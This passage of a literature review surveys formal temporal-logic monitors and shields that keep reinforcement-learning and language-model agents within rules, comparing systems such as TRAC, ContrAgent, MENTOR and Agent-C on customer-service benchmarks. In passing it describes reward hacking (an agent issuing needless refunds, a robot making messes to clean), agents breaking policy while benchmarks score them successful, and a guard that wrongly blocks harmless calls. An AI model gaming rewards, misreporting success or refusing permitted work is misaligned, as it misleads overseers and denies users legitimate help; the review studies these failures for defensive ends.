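Mallozzi and colleagues justify this change by pointing out that an agent in front of a closed door can always open it at once. Like any deadline, the change makes the rule enforceable, but the experiment therefore provides no evidence about responses that may come later.

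Although the study names all four patterns, none of its monitors needs to store information for longer than one step. The study therefore gives no evidence about true precedence, where one early event changes what the agent may do for the rest of the run.

### Turning verdicts into rewards

WiseML subtracts a fixed amount for each attempted violation. Unniyankal, Belardinelli and colleagues (2023), in *RMLGym*, let the designer attach a reward to each of a monitor's four verdicts. Their sample settings give 1 point for "true", −1 for "false", and 0 for both "currently true" and "currently false". (These correspond to the four verdicts described earlier, from "permanently satisfied" to "permanently violated".)

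With these settings, the patterns would give the refund agent very different rewards. Under an absence rule, it would lose a point for a misdirected refund and otherwise earn nothing. Under the precedence rule, it would earn a point for getting an approval, even for a customer who is owed no refund. Neither final verdict on the response rule can occur while the run continues, so the agent would earn 0 whatever it did and have no reason to send a confirmation.

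The designer could set the reward for "currently false" to −0.1 to penalize every step with an unconfirmed refund, but then the agent can avoid the penalty by issuing no refunds. If the designer instead rewards each confirmed refund, the agent could earn more by issuing refunds that nobody needs. *Keeping Intelligence under Control* gives a similar example of a cleaning robot that earns points for cleaning and learns to make a mess first.

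Even a well-chosen penalty does not keep the agent safe during training, because the agent has to break the rule before it can learn from the penalty. Könighofer and colleagues conclude that reward shaping needs a separate restriction on what the agent may try. WiseML's enforcing mode is one such restriction.

### Can an agent learn a pattern with a guarantee?

An agent that had reliably learned a rule would not need an enforcer after training. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, asked when training can guarantee this kind of learning. They used a standard definition, "probably approximately correct" (PAC), in which the user chooses two small numbers, ε and δ. After a limited number of training steps, the algorithm must produce a policy, or way of choosing actions. With probability at least 1 − δ, this policy's chance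 of satisfying the rule must be within ε of the best possible chance.

The limit on training must grow at most polynomially in the number of states and actions, 1/ε and 1/δ. It must not depend on the probabilities in the environment, because the agent does not know them.

Yang and colleagues proved that an LTL formula is learnable in this sense if and only if it is "finitary", meaning there is a fixed number H such that the first H steps of any run settle whether the formula is true.

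Their argument, adapted to the refund agent, shows why. Suppose the agent issues a refund at every step, forever, and can pay through either of two services. One sends each refund to the wrong account with a small probability p, and the other never does. The agent doesn't know which is which. The rule is □¬misdirected. The agent satisfies the rule with certainty if it always uses the good service, but if it always uses the bad one, it will eventually misdirect a refund with probability 1, however small p is.

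Now let the agent make N trial refunds. With probability at least (1 − p)^N, none of them goes astray. The two services then look the same, and the agent can do no better than guess, which is wrong half the time. To keep the chance of a wrong choice at or below δ, it needs

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

For δ = 0.1, this gives:

| Probability that the bad service misdirects a refund | Trial refunds needed, at least |
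|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 161 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,609 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 16,094 |

No fixed number of trials is enough, because p could always be smaller. Yang and colleagues also ran existing learning algorithms on a pair of environments like these, and the number of samples needed rose steeply as p fell.

None of the four patterns is finitary when it covers a whole run of unlimited length. For absence and universality, a violation can always come at step H + 1. For precedence, a run may have had neither a refund nor an approval by step H, and either could still come first. For response, the agent could issue another refund after step H and never confirm it.

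Absence is one of the easiest patterns to monitor, but learning to avoid misdirected refunds is hard because the agent has to know about events that may be too rare to appear in training.

A fixed limit on run length removes the obstacle. If every conversation ends within 40 steps, all four patterns become finitary. A danger too rare to find in training is then unlikely to cause harm within one run. With p = 1 in 10,000, the bad service misdirects a refund in at most 0.4% of conversations. That may be within the chosen ε, but a company with a million conversations a year could still have about 4,000 misdirected refunds.

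The theorem also concerns algorithms that have to work in every possible environment. The refund agent's environment is much easier for rule 2, "no refund before approval". Calling the refund tool always counts as a refund, so the agent has no hidden probability to learn, and it can always comply by not calling the tool. The result matters more for rules whose violation depends partly on chance, for example on whether a payment service misdirects money.

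### Guarantees that need more knowledge or more time

One way to avoid the theorem's limit is to give the algorithm information about the environment. The algorithm in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) takes a number called the ε-recurrence time, which is roughly how long a run has to be before it shows what the agent will keep doing forever. In the example with the two payment services, this time grows as p shrinks. Given this number, the algorithm has a PAC guarantee for any LTL formula.

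The user still has to determine the number. Perez and colleagues show how to bound it using the smallest nonzero probability in the environment, but the bound can be enormous. With 10 states, a smallest probability of 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the bound is about 600 billion steps, though the true value may be far lower.

The algorithm also assumes that any action it has tried too few times will lead to success. This encourages the agent to explore, but under an absence rule the agent will try actions that may break the rule. The guarantee covers only the finished policy, so it doesn't rule out violations during training.

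Order patterns also require the agent to know what has already happened. To learn rule 2, for example, it has to know whether an approval has already come, which the customer's latest message may not show. The usual solution is to add the state of the rule's automaton to the agent's observations. Perez and colleagues do this, and so does *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), which uses this method to learn LTL rules without first building a model of the environment.

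The method in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) needs no advance knowledge, but it has no fixed limit on training. The agent learns to reach a target state with the highest possible probability. Learning to satisfy any LTL rule reduces to this task, where the targets are states from which the agent can satisfy the rule with probability 1.

In stage k, the algorithm uses 1/2^k as its estimate of the smallest nonzero probability in the environment, and sets both ε and δ to the same value. Eventually the estimate is low enough, and ε is smaller than the gap between the best policy and the next best. From then on, each stage returns an optimal policy with probability at least 1 − 1/2^k. The failure probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail, and the algorithm returns only optimal policies from some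 stage on.

This does not contradict Yang and colleagues, because nobody can tell when that point has come without knowing the environment's probabilities. In experiments on nine standard benchmarks, the policies' success rates settled at stage 2 in the median case. On the one benchmark that Palasamudram and colleagues describe in detail, the algorithm's upper and lower bounds on the success rate began to converge only around stage 16. An agent can thus behave optimally long before anyone can prove it, and an owner needs that proof to decide when to remove the monitor.

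### Shields during and after training

A shield avoids the learning problem by restricting the agent instead of teaching it, but computing the shield requires a model of the environment. Pranger and Könighofer (2026) say in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* that researchers have seldom used shields in practice because the tools were hard to connect to ordinary learning software and the models took expertise to write. Their library, TempestPy, connects the tools to this software. It includes an extended version of MiniGrid, the collection of gridworlds on which Mallozzi and colleagues based theirs, and writes the models for these grids automatically.

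TempestPy computes the risk of each action, which is the probability of a violation if the agent takes that action now and then behaves as safely as possible. The designer sets a threshold, and the shield permits only actions whose risk doesn't exceed it. In the sample program, the threshold is a 5% risk of reaching an unsafe state within 15 steps. If no action meets the threshold, the shield permits the least risky ones.

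A shield that applies a 5% threshold to each action can still let the risk over the whole run exceed 5%. Suppose an action has a 5% chance of causing a violation and otherwise leaves the agent in a perfectly safe state. The shield permits it every time, so after 14 uses the chance of at least one violation is 1 − 0.95^14, or 51%.

The type of shield also affects what the agent can learn. A preemptive shield removes unsafe actions before the agent chooses, so the agent never learns what is wrong with them. It also requires a learning algorithm that accepts a changing list of permitted actions. A post-posed shield works with any algorithm and lets the designer penalize unsafe proposals, as WiseML does. Könighofer and colleagues note that, in either case, the guarantee holds only while the shield is in use. They also report that other researchers wrote 43 safety rules for 31 Atari games, a larger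 test than the gridworlds. The resulting shields looked only a limited number of steps ahead but produced the safest Atari agents available as of the 2022 survey.

These shields enforce safety properties. In *Follow the STARs*, Anand and colleagues tested whether their shield for liveness properties, described in the previous section, can make a trained agent do something repeatedly, using 383 random grids with 5 to 13 cells on each side. A robot had learned to maximize reward, and the shield then required it to keep returning to a certain region (□◇region). This requirement is the response pattern with a trigger that is always true.

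Each robot ran for 100,000 steps. The more strongly the shield intervened, the more often the robot visited the region and the less reward it collected. The loss was greater when the region was far from the reward. Anand and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the designer can make the loss of reward as small as they like by weakening the shield enough. One condition is that the agent can satisfy the rule from every state.

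For comparison, they made the robot's choices more random without guiding it anywhere. At a similar level of reward, this robot visited the region far less often. They could not compare their shield with the closest existing ones because the software was not accessible. The second test used a simulated lunar lander that had learned to touch down safely, but not necessarily on the landing pad. The shield directed it to the pad.

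The robot may not have needed a shield to satisfy its rule. Anand and colleagues point out that if every cell stays within reach and the robot gives every action some probability, however small, it will keep returning to the region by chance with probability 1, though the visits may be very far apart. The formula □◇region is therefore true of the robot with or without the shield. The shield makes the visits more frequent, which the formula does not require.

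## Do pattern monitors keep language-model agents within their rules?

An enforcer that blocks every call that would break a formula keeps the agent within that formula by design. Only experiments can show whether the agent still finishes its work, whether a language model could check the calls equally well, and whether the formulas cover the rules that matter.

Four studies address these questions. In all of them, formal monitors reduced violations or detected them better than most of the alternatives, usually with little disruption to the agent's work. But stronger agents tended to benefit less, and parts of the studies' designs favored the monitors.

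| System | Study | What the monitor does | Newest commercial models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAC | Alamdari and colleagues | Audits logs, and steers the agent when it predicts a violation | GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| ContrAgent | Xiao and colleagues | Blocks calls, and scores recorded runs | Gemini 2.5 Flash (live), GPT-5 (recorded) |
| MENTOR | Anand and colleagues | Blocks calls and suggests better ones | GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 |
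| Agent-C | Kamath and colleagues | Blocks calls and has the model try again | Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 |

### Can a language model judge the order of events?

The simplest monitor would be a second language model that reads the rules and the log. Alamdari and colleagues compared such monitors with TRAC. Several language-model agents first worked in three simulated environments, where they planned truck deliveries, cooked a meal in a text-based game and carried out a science exercise with a thermometer. Each agent had a list of rules. The truck environment had 27 rules, including one that package 2 should arrive before package 1. The cook had to examine any item in the step after taking it. The science agent had to measure a substance's temperature before putting it in a box.

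The auditors then had to find every violation in the finished logs. Some judges received only the log and the rules in English. Others also received examples of compliance and violation, and one version added a list of the propositions true at each step. In TRAC, the language model only labelled propositions as true or false, and a formal monitor used progression to check their order.

The study scored each auditor with F1, which combines precision (the share of its reports that are correct) and recall (the share of the true cases that it reports):

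F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall).

TRAC had the highest F1 in all three environments. Even with a small model as its labelling function, it beat the largest models acting as judges. Giving the judges the true propositions did not reliably help them, which suggests that they had trouble with the order of events and not just with recognizing the events.

This comparison favors TRAC because the "ground truth" came from the same formal monitor with perfect labels. TRAC could lose points only through a wrong label, while a judge could also lose points by reading a rule differently from the formula. The monitor also restarts after every final verdict, which can make it reject a compliant run under a precedence rule, as an earlier section explained. Such an error in the reference would lower the judges' scores but not TRAC's. The reference labels describe the state of the environment,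 which may avoid this problem, but verdicts from human auditors would have been a fairer standard.

A second set of tests doesn't depend on the monitor. Alamdari and colleagues generated random traces with steps such as "a red oval (number 19) alongside a deer" and asked models whether each trace satisfied a formula. Half of the traces did. The simple formula was

◇(A ∧ X◇B),

which means that A happens at some step and B at a later one. The gap between A and B ranged from 1 to 1,000 steps. Smaller models became less accurate at a gap of about 10 and eventually did little better than guessing. The strongest models stayed accurate on this formula. But on a longer formula with 16 alternative sequences of events, they too got worse as the gap grew. More rules at once, or more objects in each step, had a similar effect.

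The study presented absence, universality, response and constrained response in everyday English, in precise English, and in precise English with the LTL formula. No version reliably improved accuracy across models and patterns.

However, the models had to answer without tools. A judge that can run code could write a short program to check the order of events, and that program would itself be a formal monitor.

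Judges also do better when a violation depends on the meaning of the text. Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on R-Judge, which contains 571 records of agents' conversations and actions that people labelled safe or unsafe. Its F1 score was 91.8%, against 74.4% for GPT-4o and about 89% for humans. AgentAuditor, a language-model judge that looks up similar past cases, scored higher than ContrAgent. The records that ContrAgent missed were unsafe because of what the text meant, which a check of tool calls cannot detect.

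### Assumptions and guarantees

Some violations are not the agent's fault. An agent that has to stay within an authorized refund limit cannot do so reliably if the service that supplies the limit returns nonsense. ContrAgent therefore divides each rule, which it calls a contract, into two formulas. The assumption A describes what the environment has to provide, and the guarantee G describes what the agent then has to do. The agent complies if its trace satisfies

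A → G.

In an example by Xiao and colleagues, A is the condition that a policy service provides valid authorization information, and G is the condition that the agent issues refunds only within the authorized limit.

An assumption may mention only facts that the environment decides, such as tool results, user input and permissions. Otherwise the agent could free itself from a guarantee by breaking the assumption. The trigger of a response rule is different from an assumption. In □(refund → ◇confirmation), the agent makes the refund, which creates a duty during the run, so the whole formula belongs in the guarantee.

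During a run, a contract has one of three statuses:

| Status | Condition |
|---|---|
| Idle | The run has permanently violated the assumption |
| Fail | The run has permanently violated the guarantee, but not the assumption |
| Active | Neither of these; a duty may still be outstanding |

A → G alone would let the agent do anything once the environment had failed. When enforcing contracts, ContrAgent also intervenes, for example by withholding a tool result from the agent, if an event would permanently violate an assumption. When it scores recorded runs, the statuses distinguish the agent's failures from the environment's.

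It is unclear how much the assumptions contribute in practice. In the worked refund example, the assumption is simply "true", and the paper reports no comparison of contracts with and without assumptions.

### Agent-C's constraint language

Agent-C has its own language, with five basic constructs. P and P′ stand for tools, and φ and ψ stand for conditions on the calls.

| Construct | Meaning | Closest pattern |
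|---|---|---|
| Forall(P, φ) | Every call of P satisfies φ | Universality, or absence if φ forbids something |
| Before(P, φ, P′, ψ) | If a call of P satisfies φ, an earlier call of P′ satisfies ψ | Precedence |
| After(P, φ, P′, ψ) | If a call of P satisfies φ, a later call of P′ satisfies ψ | Response |
| Exists(P, φ) | Some call of P satisfies φ | Existence |
| Seq(P, φ, P′, ψ) | A call of P that satisfies φ occurs, and a later call of P′ satisfies ψ | None of the four |

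The second condition can compare the two calls. For the refund agent, "Before" could require an approval with the same order number as the refund, though one approval would still permit repeated refunds on that order. Conditions can also use the results of earlier calls and data stored by the tools. In an example by Kamath and colleagues, the agent may open an order only after a customer lookup by email has returned the owner of that order.

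Before each call runs, Agent-C uses a solver to check whether the trace so far, with the new call added, could still continue in a way that satisfies all the rules. If not, Agent-C rejects the call and samples again. It can regenerate the call from an earlier point if the model is open-weight, but has to request a whole new call from a commercial model, whose token probabilities it cannot see. After a fixed number of failures, it gives the model an error message.

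Kamath and colleagues prove that every call the system returns keeps the trace compliant in this sense. The proof is less useful for "After" rules, because an unfinished run can usually still satisfy them. When the model tries to end the session, the solver checks whether the rules allow it. If a required call is missing, the session can still end with an error status, but the guarantee covers only sessions that end normally.

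### Can the agent still finish its work?

Xiao and colleagues tested blocking on SOPBench, which has seven customer-service domains, including a bank, a hotel and a library. The policy permits the customer's goal in some tasks and forbids it in others. "Success" is the share of permitted tasks that the agent completes. "Safety" is the share of forbidden tasks in which the forbidden action does not go through. The agent, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was given 40 tasks in each domain.

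Each cell below gives success and then safety, in percent.

| Condition | All tasks | Tasks with 1–2 constraints | Tasks with 10 or more | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules and no guard | 91 / 32 | 93 / 79 | 100 / 0 | – |
| Rules in the prompt | 64 / 94 | 87 / 100 | 18 / 84 | 0.9 seconds |
| A second language model judges each call | 24 / 98 | 68 / 100 | 6 / 96 | 1.3 seconds |
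| ContrAgent | 90 / 98 | 78 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 0.1 seconds |

The prompt and the language-model guard both prevented most forbidden actions, but they stopped the agent from doing much of its permitted work. The problem was worse with longer policies. With ten or more constraints, the prompted agent completed only 18% of permitted tasks.

For short policies of one or two constraints, the prompted and monitored agents both had perfect safety, but the prompted agent completed 87% of permitted tasks and the monitored agent 78%. No condition combined the prompt with a monitor, although an owner would probably write the rules into the prompt and also enforce them with a monitor.

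ContrAgent's safety depended less on the quality of the agent than the prompt's did. With the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, safety fell from 94% to 45% under the prompt but stayed at 98% under ContrAgent. The success rate under ContrAgent fell from 90% to 68%, because a monitor cannot make an agent better at its task. In the healthcare domain, even the stronger agent sometimes gave up after a block when it could have tried again, which lowered success from 90% to 83%.

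The 98% is less impressive than it looks because SOPBench supplies its rules as a structured graph of constraints, which made the contracts easier to write than they would be for an ordinary policy document. The monitors also did much worse in a second test, on 5,435 recorded unsafe runs by 23 models. They caught about 75% of these runs, and only 55% of those by Gemini 2.5 Flash. With a 55% detection rate, safety in the live test would have risen from 32% to about 69%. The recorded runs may contain subtler violations, but Xiao and colleagues do not explain the difference. They attribute the misses to gaps in the contracts, because perfect labels for the most influential proposition raised detection by only 0.3 percentage points. The monitors raised false alarms on under 1% of safe runs for 19 of the 23 models.

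ContrAgent grew out of open-source software from Sponsio Labs, and two of the study's three authors, including the first, list an affiliation with that company. They may therefore have a commercial interest in the results. The study also replayed recorded prompt injections, which are attacks hidden in the text a tool returns, and found that the monitors would have stopped many of them.

Agent-C's results support the same conclusion. Kamath and colleagues tested it on the retail and airline tasks of τ-bench, plus 17 adversarial tasks for each domain. They measured conformance, which is how well the agent keeps to the policy, and utility, which counts only the tasks it completes while complying.

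| Agent | Conformance without a guard | Conformance with Agent-C | Utility without a guard | Utility with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% | 100% | 71.8% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5 | 83.7% | 100% | 66.1% | 70.6% |

Open-weight agents had an average conformance of 38% without a guard. This rose to 74% with DynaGuard, a language-model judge, to 82% with the fixed-rule enforcer AgentSpec, and to 100% with Agent-C. On the retail tasks, however, the utility of the open-weight model Qwen3-32B fell from 26% without a guard to 10% with DynaGuard, while it rose to 37% with AgentSpec and 53% with Agent-C.

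The design is meant to guarantee perfect conformance, so achieving it mainly shows that the software works. Part of the gain in utility may also come from how utility is defined, since an unguarded agent gets no credit for a task it completes by breaking a rule.

A perfect score also cannot show that the formulas match the policy. The retail policy allows a refund to a gift card only if the customer already has the card, but the published formula accepts any payment ID containing the text "gift_card". It would therefore accept an invented card with such an ID, though another part of the system may catch it.

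### Does it help to suggest the next step?

A guard that only blocks calls can leave the agent stuck. In one airline task, DynaGuard blocked 50 calls in a row, including harmless lookups, because it wrongly required the user's confirmation first. The agent cycled through the same few calls until it reached the limit.

MENTOR tries to prevent this by naming a compliant tool call whenever it blocks a call. Anand and colleagues compared it with AgentSpec, DynaGuard and Progent. Progent checks calls against rules that a language model updates during the run. The comparison used four domains from MANTRA, a benchmark for following written manuals: IT operations, a fictional clinic, and retail and airline tasks adapted from τ²-bench. The agent receives the request at the start and then works only through tool calls, because MENTOR does not check what an agent says to people.

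The table shows the average success rate in a single run for four open-weight agents (Llama 3.1, Qwen3, Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4). MENTOR delivered its advice as text in the tool output.

| Guard | Operations | Clinic | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 51% | 31% | 45% |
| AgentSpec | 65% | 48% | 39% | 51% |
| Progent | 58% | 48% | 34% | 46% |
| DynaGuard | 36% | 48% | 26% | 36% |
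| MENTOR | 76% | 72% | 48% | 65% |

The same automatic process translated the rules for AgentSpec and MENTOR, so poor translation probably does not explain AgentSpec's lower scores. But MENTOR also used a language model as its labelling function, whereas AgentSpec used keywords, and MENTOR could correct the arguments of a call. No test removed only the advice, so its contribution is unknown.

The weakest agent, Llama 3.1, did not always follow MENTOR's advice. In one clinic task, it tried to give a patient milk before checking the inventory. MENTOR blocked the call and told the agent to check first, but the agent tried other calls and never treated the patient. It succeeded with the token shield, which prevented it from writing the forbidden tool name.

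For two small commercial models, the study's main measure was the share of tasks that an agent completed correctly in all five of five runs:

| Domain | GPT-5.4 mini alone | With MENTOR | Claude Haiku 4.5 alone | With MENTOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 62% | 77% | 64% | 72% |
| Clinic | 49% | 63% | 58% | 72% |
| Retail | 21% | 40% | 23% | 26% |
| Airline | 34% | 61% | 55% | 64% |

The standard errors are between 5 and 8 percentage points, so Haiku's rise from 23% to 26% on retail tasks could easily be chance. On airline tasks, Haiku's success rate in a single run was 67% both with and without MENTOR. The share of airline tasks Haiku solved at least once in five runs fell slightly with MENTOR, from 75% to 70%. MENTOR may have made Haiku more consistent on these tasks, but it didn't help Haiku solve more of them.

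The unshielded scores are also inconsistent. The same Gemma 4 agent scores 23% on the clinic tasks in the main results but 42% on the same tasks in another table. This 19-point difference is at least as large as all but one of the gains in the table above.

MENTOR's four authors also created MANTRA, so a result on someone else's benchmark is useful. They also tested MENTOR on AgentOrca, which appears to be another name for SOPBench, since both studies cite the same paper for it. On AgentOrca's banking tasks, MENTOR raised five-run success from 0% to 76% for Llama 3.1, but only from 82% to 90% for the stronger Qwen3.6.

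TRAC can intervene before a violation as well. It samples possible continuations to estimate the risk of a violation in the next three steps. If the risk is too high, it does one of three things, depending on the version:

- It samples five outputs and picks the one with the fewest predicted violations.
- It adds a reminder of the remaining formula, in English, to the prompt.
- It takes the next action from a copy of the model that knows only the rules and not the task.

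In 40 runs per method in each environment, every model had fewer violations under at least one of the three methods, without a significant loss of task performance. This is an easy standard to meet, because even if none of the methods had any effect and their results varied independently, at least one would look better than the baseline about three times in four. Alamdari and colleagues chose agents that could do the tasks but still broke the rules fairly often, so the benefit for stronger agents may be smaller.

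### Does success mean that the agent kept the rules?

Many benchmarks measure only the result, such as whether the database ends up in the right state. Xiao and colleagues used ContrAgent to check how agents had reached that result in recorded runs of τ²-bench, a set of customer-service conversations. Their 37 contracts covered the policy rules that a program can check from tool names, arguments and the order of calls, but not those that depend on facts in the database.

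Each model tried every task four times. The first number in each cell is the percentage of tasks with the right result all four times. The second is the percentage of tasks that also had no rule violation in any try.

| Model | Retail | Airline | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | 59.6 / 0 | 36.0 / 0 | 25.4 / 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 52.6 / 46.5 | 40.0 / 28.0 | 19.3 / 12.3 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 38.6 / 13.2 | 26.0 / 14.0 | 17.5 / 2.6 |
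| o4-mini | 45.6 / 41.2 | 38.0 / 30.0 | 26.3 / 12.3 |

Claude 3.7's scores of zero come mostly from one rule. The policies forbid an agent from writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn, and Claude broke this rule in 97–99% of its successful runs. Without the rule, its scores rise to 59%, 26% and 19%. The rule may matter to the software around the agent, but breaking it seems unlikely to harm a customer.

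Other violations look more serious. In 46% of its successful runs on the telecom tasks, o4-mini acted before it had looked up the customer's data usage. A score that counts every violation equally cannot distinguish this from a broken formatting rule, so an agent's owner would need to see which rules it broke.

Anand and colleagues found a more basic flaw in SOP-Bench, a different benchmark with a similar name. In its patient-intake tasks, the agent looks up details such as the patient's insurance status and passes the results to a registration tool. The simulated tool returns the correct output whatever it receives, and the scoring program does not read the inputs. In 68% of the runs scored as successful, unshielded Qwen3 had passed on information that did not match the lookups.

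### Which patterns did the experiments test?

Rules in all four studies fit the patterns of the 1999 catalog, though some use deadlines or compare arguments:

| System | Absence or universality | Precedence | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAC | The cook never drops anything | Package 2 arrives before package 1 | After opening a door, the agent goes through it at the next step |
| ContrAgent | No message to the customer in the same turn as a tool call | The agent looks up data usage before acting | A confirmation follows each refund (an example, not a reported test) |
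| MENTOR | No business class without an urgent reason and a lack of economy seats | A vulnerability scan comes before an installation | The agent archives the scan report before ending the task |
| Agent-C | Refunds go only to the original payment method or a gift card | The agent identifies the customer before opening an order | Opening a file requires closing it later (an example, not a reported test) |

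Response rules without a deadline received the least testing. TRAC's response rules mostly concern the next step or the next few steps. MENTOR comes closest to testing rules without a deadline, because it prevents the agent from finishing while a required action is outstanding. The results are therefore stronger evidence about blocking forbidden calls than about getting an agent to do something later.

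The experiments provide less evidence about order than their size suggests, because between 74% and 100% of the violations that ContrAgent caught in the recorded SOPBench runs, depending on the model, concerned values or thresholds. A payment limit, for example, is a universality rule, and checking it may require only the current call and one stored number.

The studies' findings are most consistent on language-model guards. In all three studies that used one to block live agents' actions, the agents got less done than they did without a guard. But two of the three used DynaGuard, whose judge in the Agent-C study is a small model with 8 billion parameters, and a stronger judge might block fewer harmless calls.

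All the agents in these tests are older or smaller than the strongest models of December 2026. In the recorded SOPBench runs, more capable models broke the rules less often. The sample contained 14 unsafe runs by GPT-5 and 417 by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If that trend has continued, monitors now have fewer ordinary mistakes to prevent. Rare violations can still be expensive when an agent handles millions of refunds, but experiments with 40 or 50 tasks per domain are too small to measure how often they occur.

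## Can people and language models choose and write the right pattern?

A monitor checks the formula that someone wrote, which may not express the rule they had in mind. Even published formulas contain mistakes. About ten of the 555 specifications in the 1999 survey had clear errors. That is under 2%, but the count excludes any formula that looks sensible and expresses the wrong rule. In a later case, WiseML's printed formulas don't match its monitors. People make far more errors in experiments that ask them to formalize a given rule.

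### Writing a rule

In *Modeling compliance specifications in linear temporal logic*, Czepa, Amiri and colleagues (2019) compared LTL, the pattern catalog and the Event Processing Language (EPL). The pattern catalog uses structured English, such as "a precedes b". In EPL, the user writes queries over a stream of events and states how each match changes the verdict.

The participants were 215 computer science students in Vienna, 149 in a bachelor's course and 66 in a master's course. Each received one notation at random, with study material a week in advance, and then had up to 90 minutes to formalize five tasks on paper. One rule required contractors to hand out a pamphlet about lead paint before they renovate certain older buildings. Three experts graded the answers, scoring grammar and meaning separately. The average scores for meaning were:

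| Participants | LTL | EPL | Patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's course | 28% | 38% | 50% |
| Master's course | 31% | 50% | 47% |
| At least a year of work in industry (from both courses) | 31% | 44% | 49% |

Students in every group scored higher with patterns than with LTL, and the differences were large and statistically significant. The advantage of patterns over EPL was significant only in the bachelor's course, so more experienced users may gain as much from another readable notation. Even with patterns, students earned only about half the marks on average. They had no software to test their formulas, and such software would probably have helped.

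Experts also make mistakes. Czepa and colleagues give ¬activity_2 U activity_1 as a correct translation of "activity 2 must not happen unless activity 1 has already happened". By their own definition of U, this formula also requires activity 1 to happen at some point, which the sentence does not, so the formula should use W instead.

In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied recurring mistakes in LTL. They collected questions from 90 students in a logic course, then tested the most revealing ones on 57 students from the next year's course, 29 researchers who had seen LTL before, and 11 more students who explained their reasoning aloud. The participants translated between English and LTL in both directions and judged whether given traces satisfied given formulas.

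| Task | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to LTL, wrong answers | 47% | 28% | 47% |
| LTL to English, wrong answers | 23% | 15% | 24% |

These rates probably overstate everyday errors, because the questions were ones that had already tripped people up. The kinds of mistake are more informative. Several would matter for the refund agent:

- **A missing "always".** This was the most common error in writing LTL. Without its □, rule 3 becomes refund → ◇confirmation, which concerns only a refund at the first step.
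- **Confusing U with W.** When reading formulas, half of the 57 students and nine of the 11 overlooked that "p until q" requires q to happen.
- **Being one step off.** Some people assumed that the part after "→" describes the next step. It describes the current one.
- **Assuming that things stay as they are.** Some people wrote formulas as if a light stays on until the formula turns it off. An owner could make the same assumption about a supervisor's approval.

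### Choosing a pattern and a scope

With a catalog, users don't have to write □ and W by hand, but they still have to pick the right entry. *Supporting Documentation for the 2003 SPS-Prospec Experiment*, by Mondragon and Salamah, records how people did this. Students, researchers and instructors from three universities received a 30-minute tutorial and then chose a pattern and a scope for each of ten requirements. They used the catalog's website for half of them and Prospec, a tool that guides the user with questions, for the rest. The counts below combine both tools.

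| Requirement, shortened | Correct answer | People who chose it | A common wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software calculates the entry maneuver before it switches to certain modes | Precedence, globally | 11 of 28 | Precedence, after an event (6) |
| During a withdrawal, the ATM updates the account before it gives out money | Precedence, after … until | 3 of 26 | Response, in any scope (13) |
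| From maximum braking until it stops, the train keeps a safe distance | Universality, after … until | 3 of 33 | Universality, between (14) |
| A process releases all its locks before it terminates | Absence, after … until | 0 of 29 | Precedence, globally (9) |

For the ATM, half of the participants chose the response pattern, which allows the machine to pay out first. For the train, most of those who recognized universality chose the "between" scope, which imposes no constraint if the train never stops. The earlier fraud check had the same problem.

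Global precedence is too weak for the last requirement, even though the word "before" suggests it, because it accepts a process that releases its locks, takes a new one and terminates while holding it. The official answer forbids termination from any moment when the process holds a lock until it holds none. This is equivalent to the universality rule □(terminates → released), so the one participant who chose global universality may also have been right. Global precedence is also too weak for a refund rule if a supervisor can withdraw an approval.

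The participants were new to the catalog and had only half an hour of training. Still, the results suggest that much of the difficulty is in deciding what the English sentence requires, and a ready-made formula does not help with that.

### Predicting what an agent will do

Patterns also help people read specifications. In *On the Understandability of Temporal Properties Formalized in Linear Temporal Logic*, Czepa and Zdun gave 216 participants existing specifications with traces and asked whether a stated verdict was correct. The participants understood patterns significantly better than EPL, and EPL better than LTL.

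The owner of an agent faces the harder question of whether every run that satisfies the rule will be acceptable. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested this with 62 people, 13 of them familiar with formal methods. The participants saw a game of capture the flag on a grid and a specification for the blue team's plans. They had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win, some would lose, or no plan could meet it. The specifications used signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL for numerical signals and time intervals.

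The average score was 45%. Half of the specifications were valid, so a person who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. The participants leaned towards "valid". When a specification allowed the blue team to lose, they were wrong more often than right, an error that would lead people to approve an unsafe agent. Familiarity with formal methods helped somewhat. People were almost as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

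Siu and colleagues presented each specification as a formula, as indented English or as a decision tree, and found no significant difference in accuracy. They did not test the pattern catalog. Their specifications had 17 to 49 symbols, far more than a typical pattern formula, and participants had to reason about the game as well as read the specification. A single precedence rule would surely be easier, but an agent's owner usually has many rules and must judge what they permit together.

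Patterns are clearly better than raw LTL for turning English into a formula and for checking one trace against a rule. There is no comparable evidence that they help people foresee everything an agent could do within the rules.

### How accurate are language models?

A language model can write the formula instead. Reported accuracy ranges from under 10% to over 95%, depending mostly on the sentences being translated. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2025) presents Req2LTL, a system at the top of this range. It has a language model break each sentence into a hierarchy of parts before converting it into LTL. With GPT-4o, it matched the reference formula exactly for 94.5% to 96.7% of the sentences in three standard benchmarks. An older system, NL2TL, scored about the same.

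The sentences in those benchmarks are short and regular, and use abstract placeholders for the events. This removes a large part of the work, since a real translator first has to find the propositions in the text. The creators of VLTL-Bench, a benchmark described in *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025), found that earlier high-scoring systems depended on having this step done for them. (VLTL-Bench has limited variety itself, with 43 templates.)

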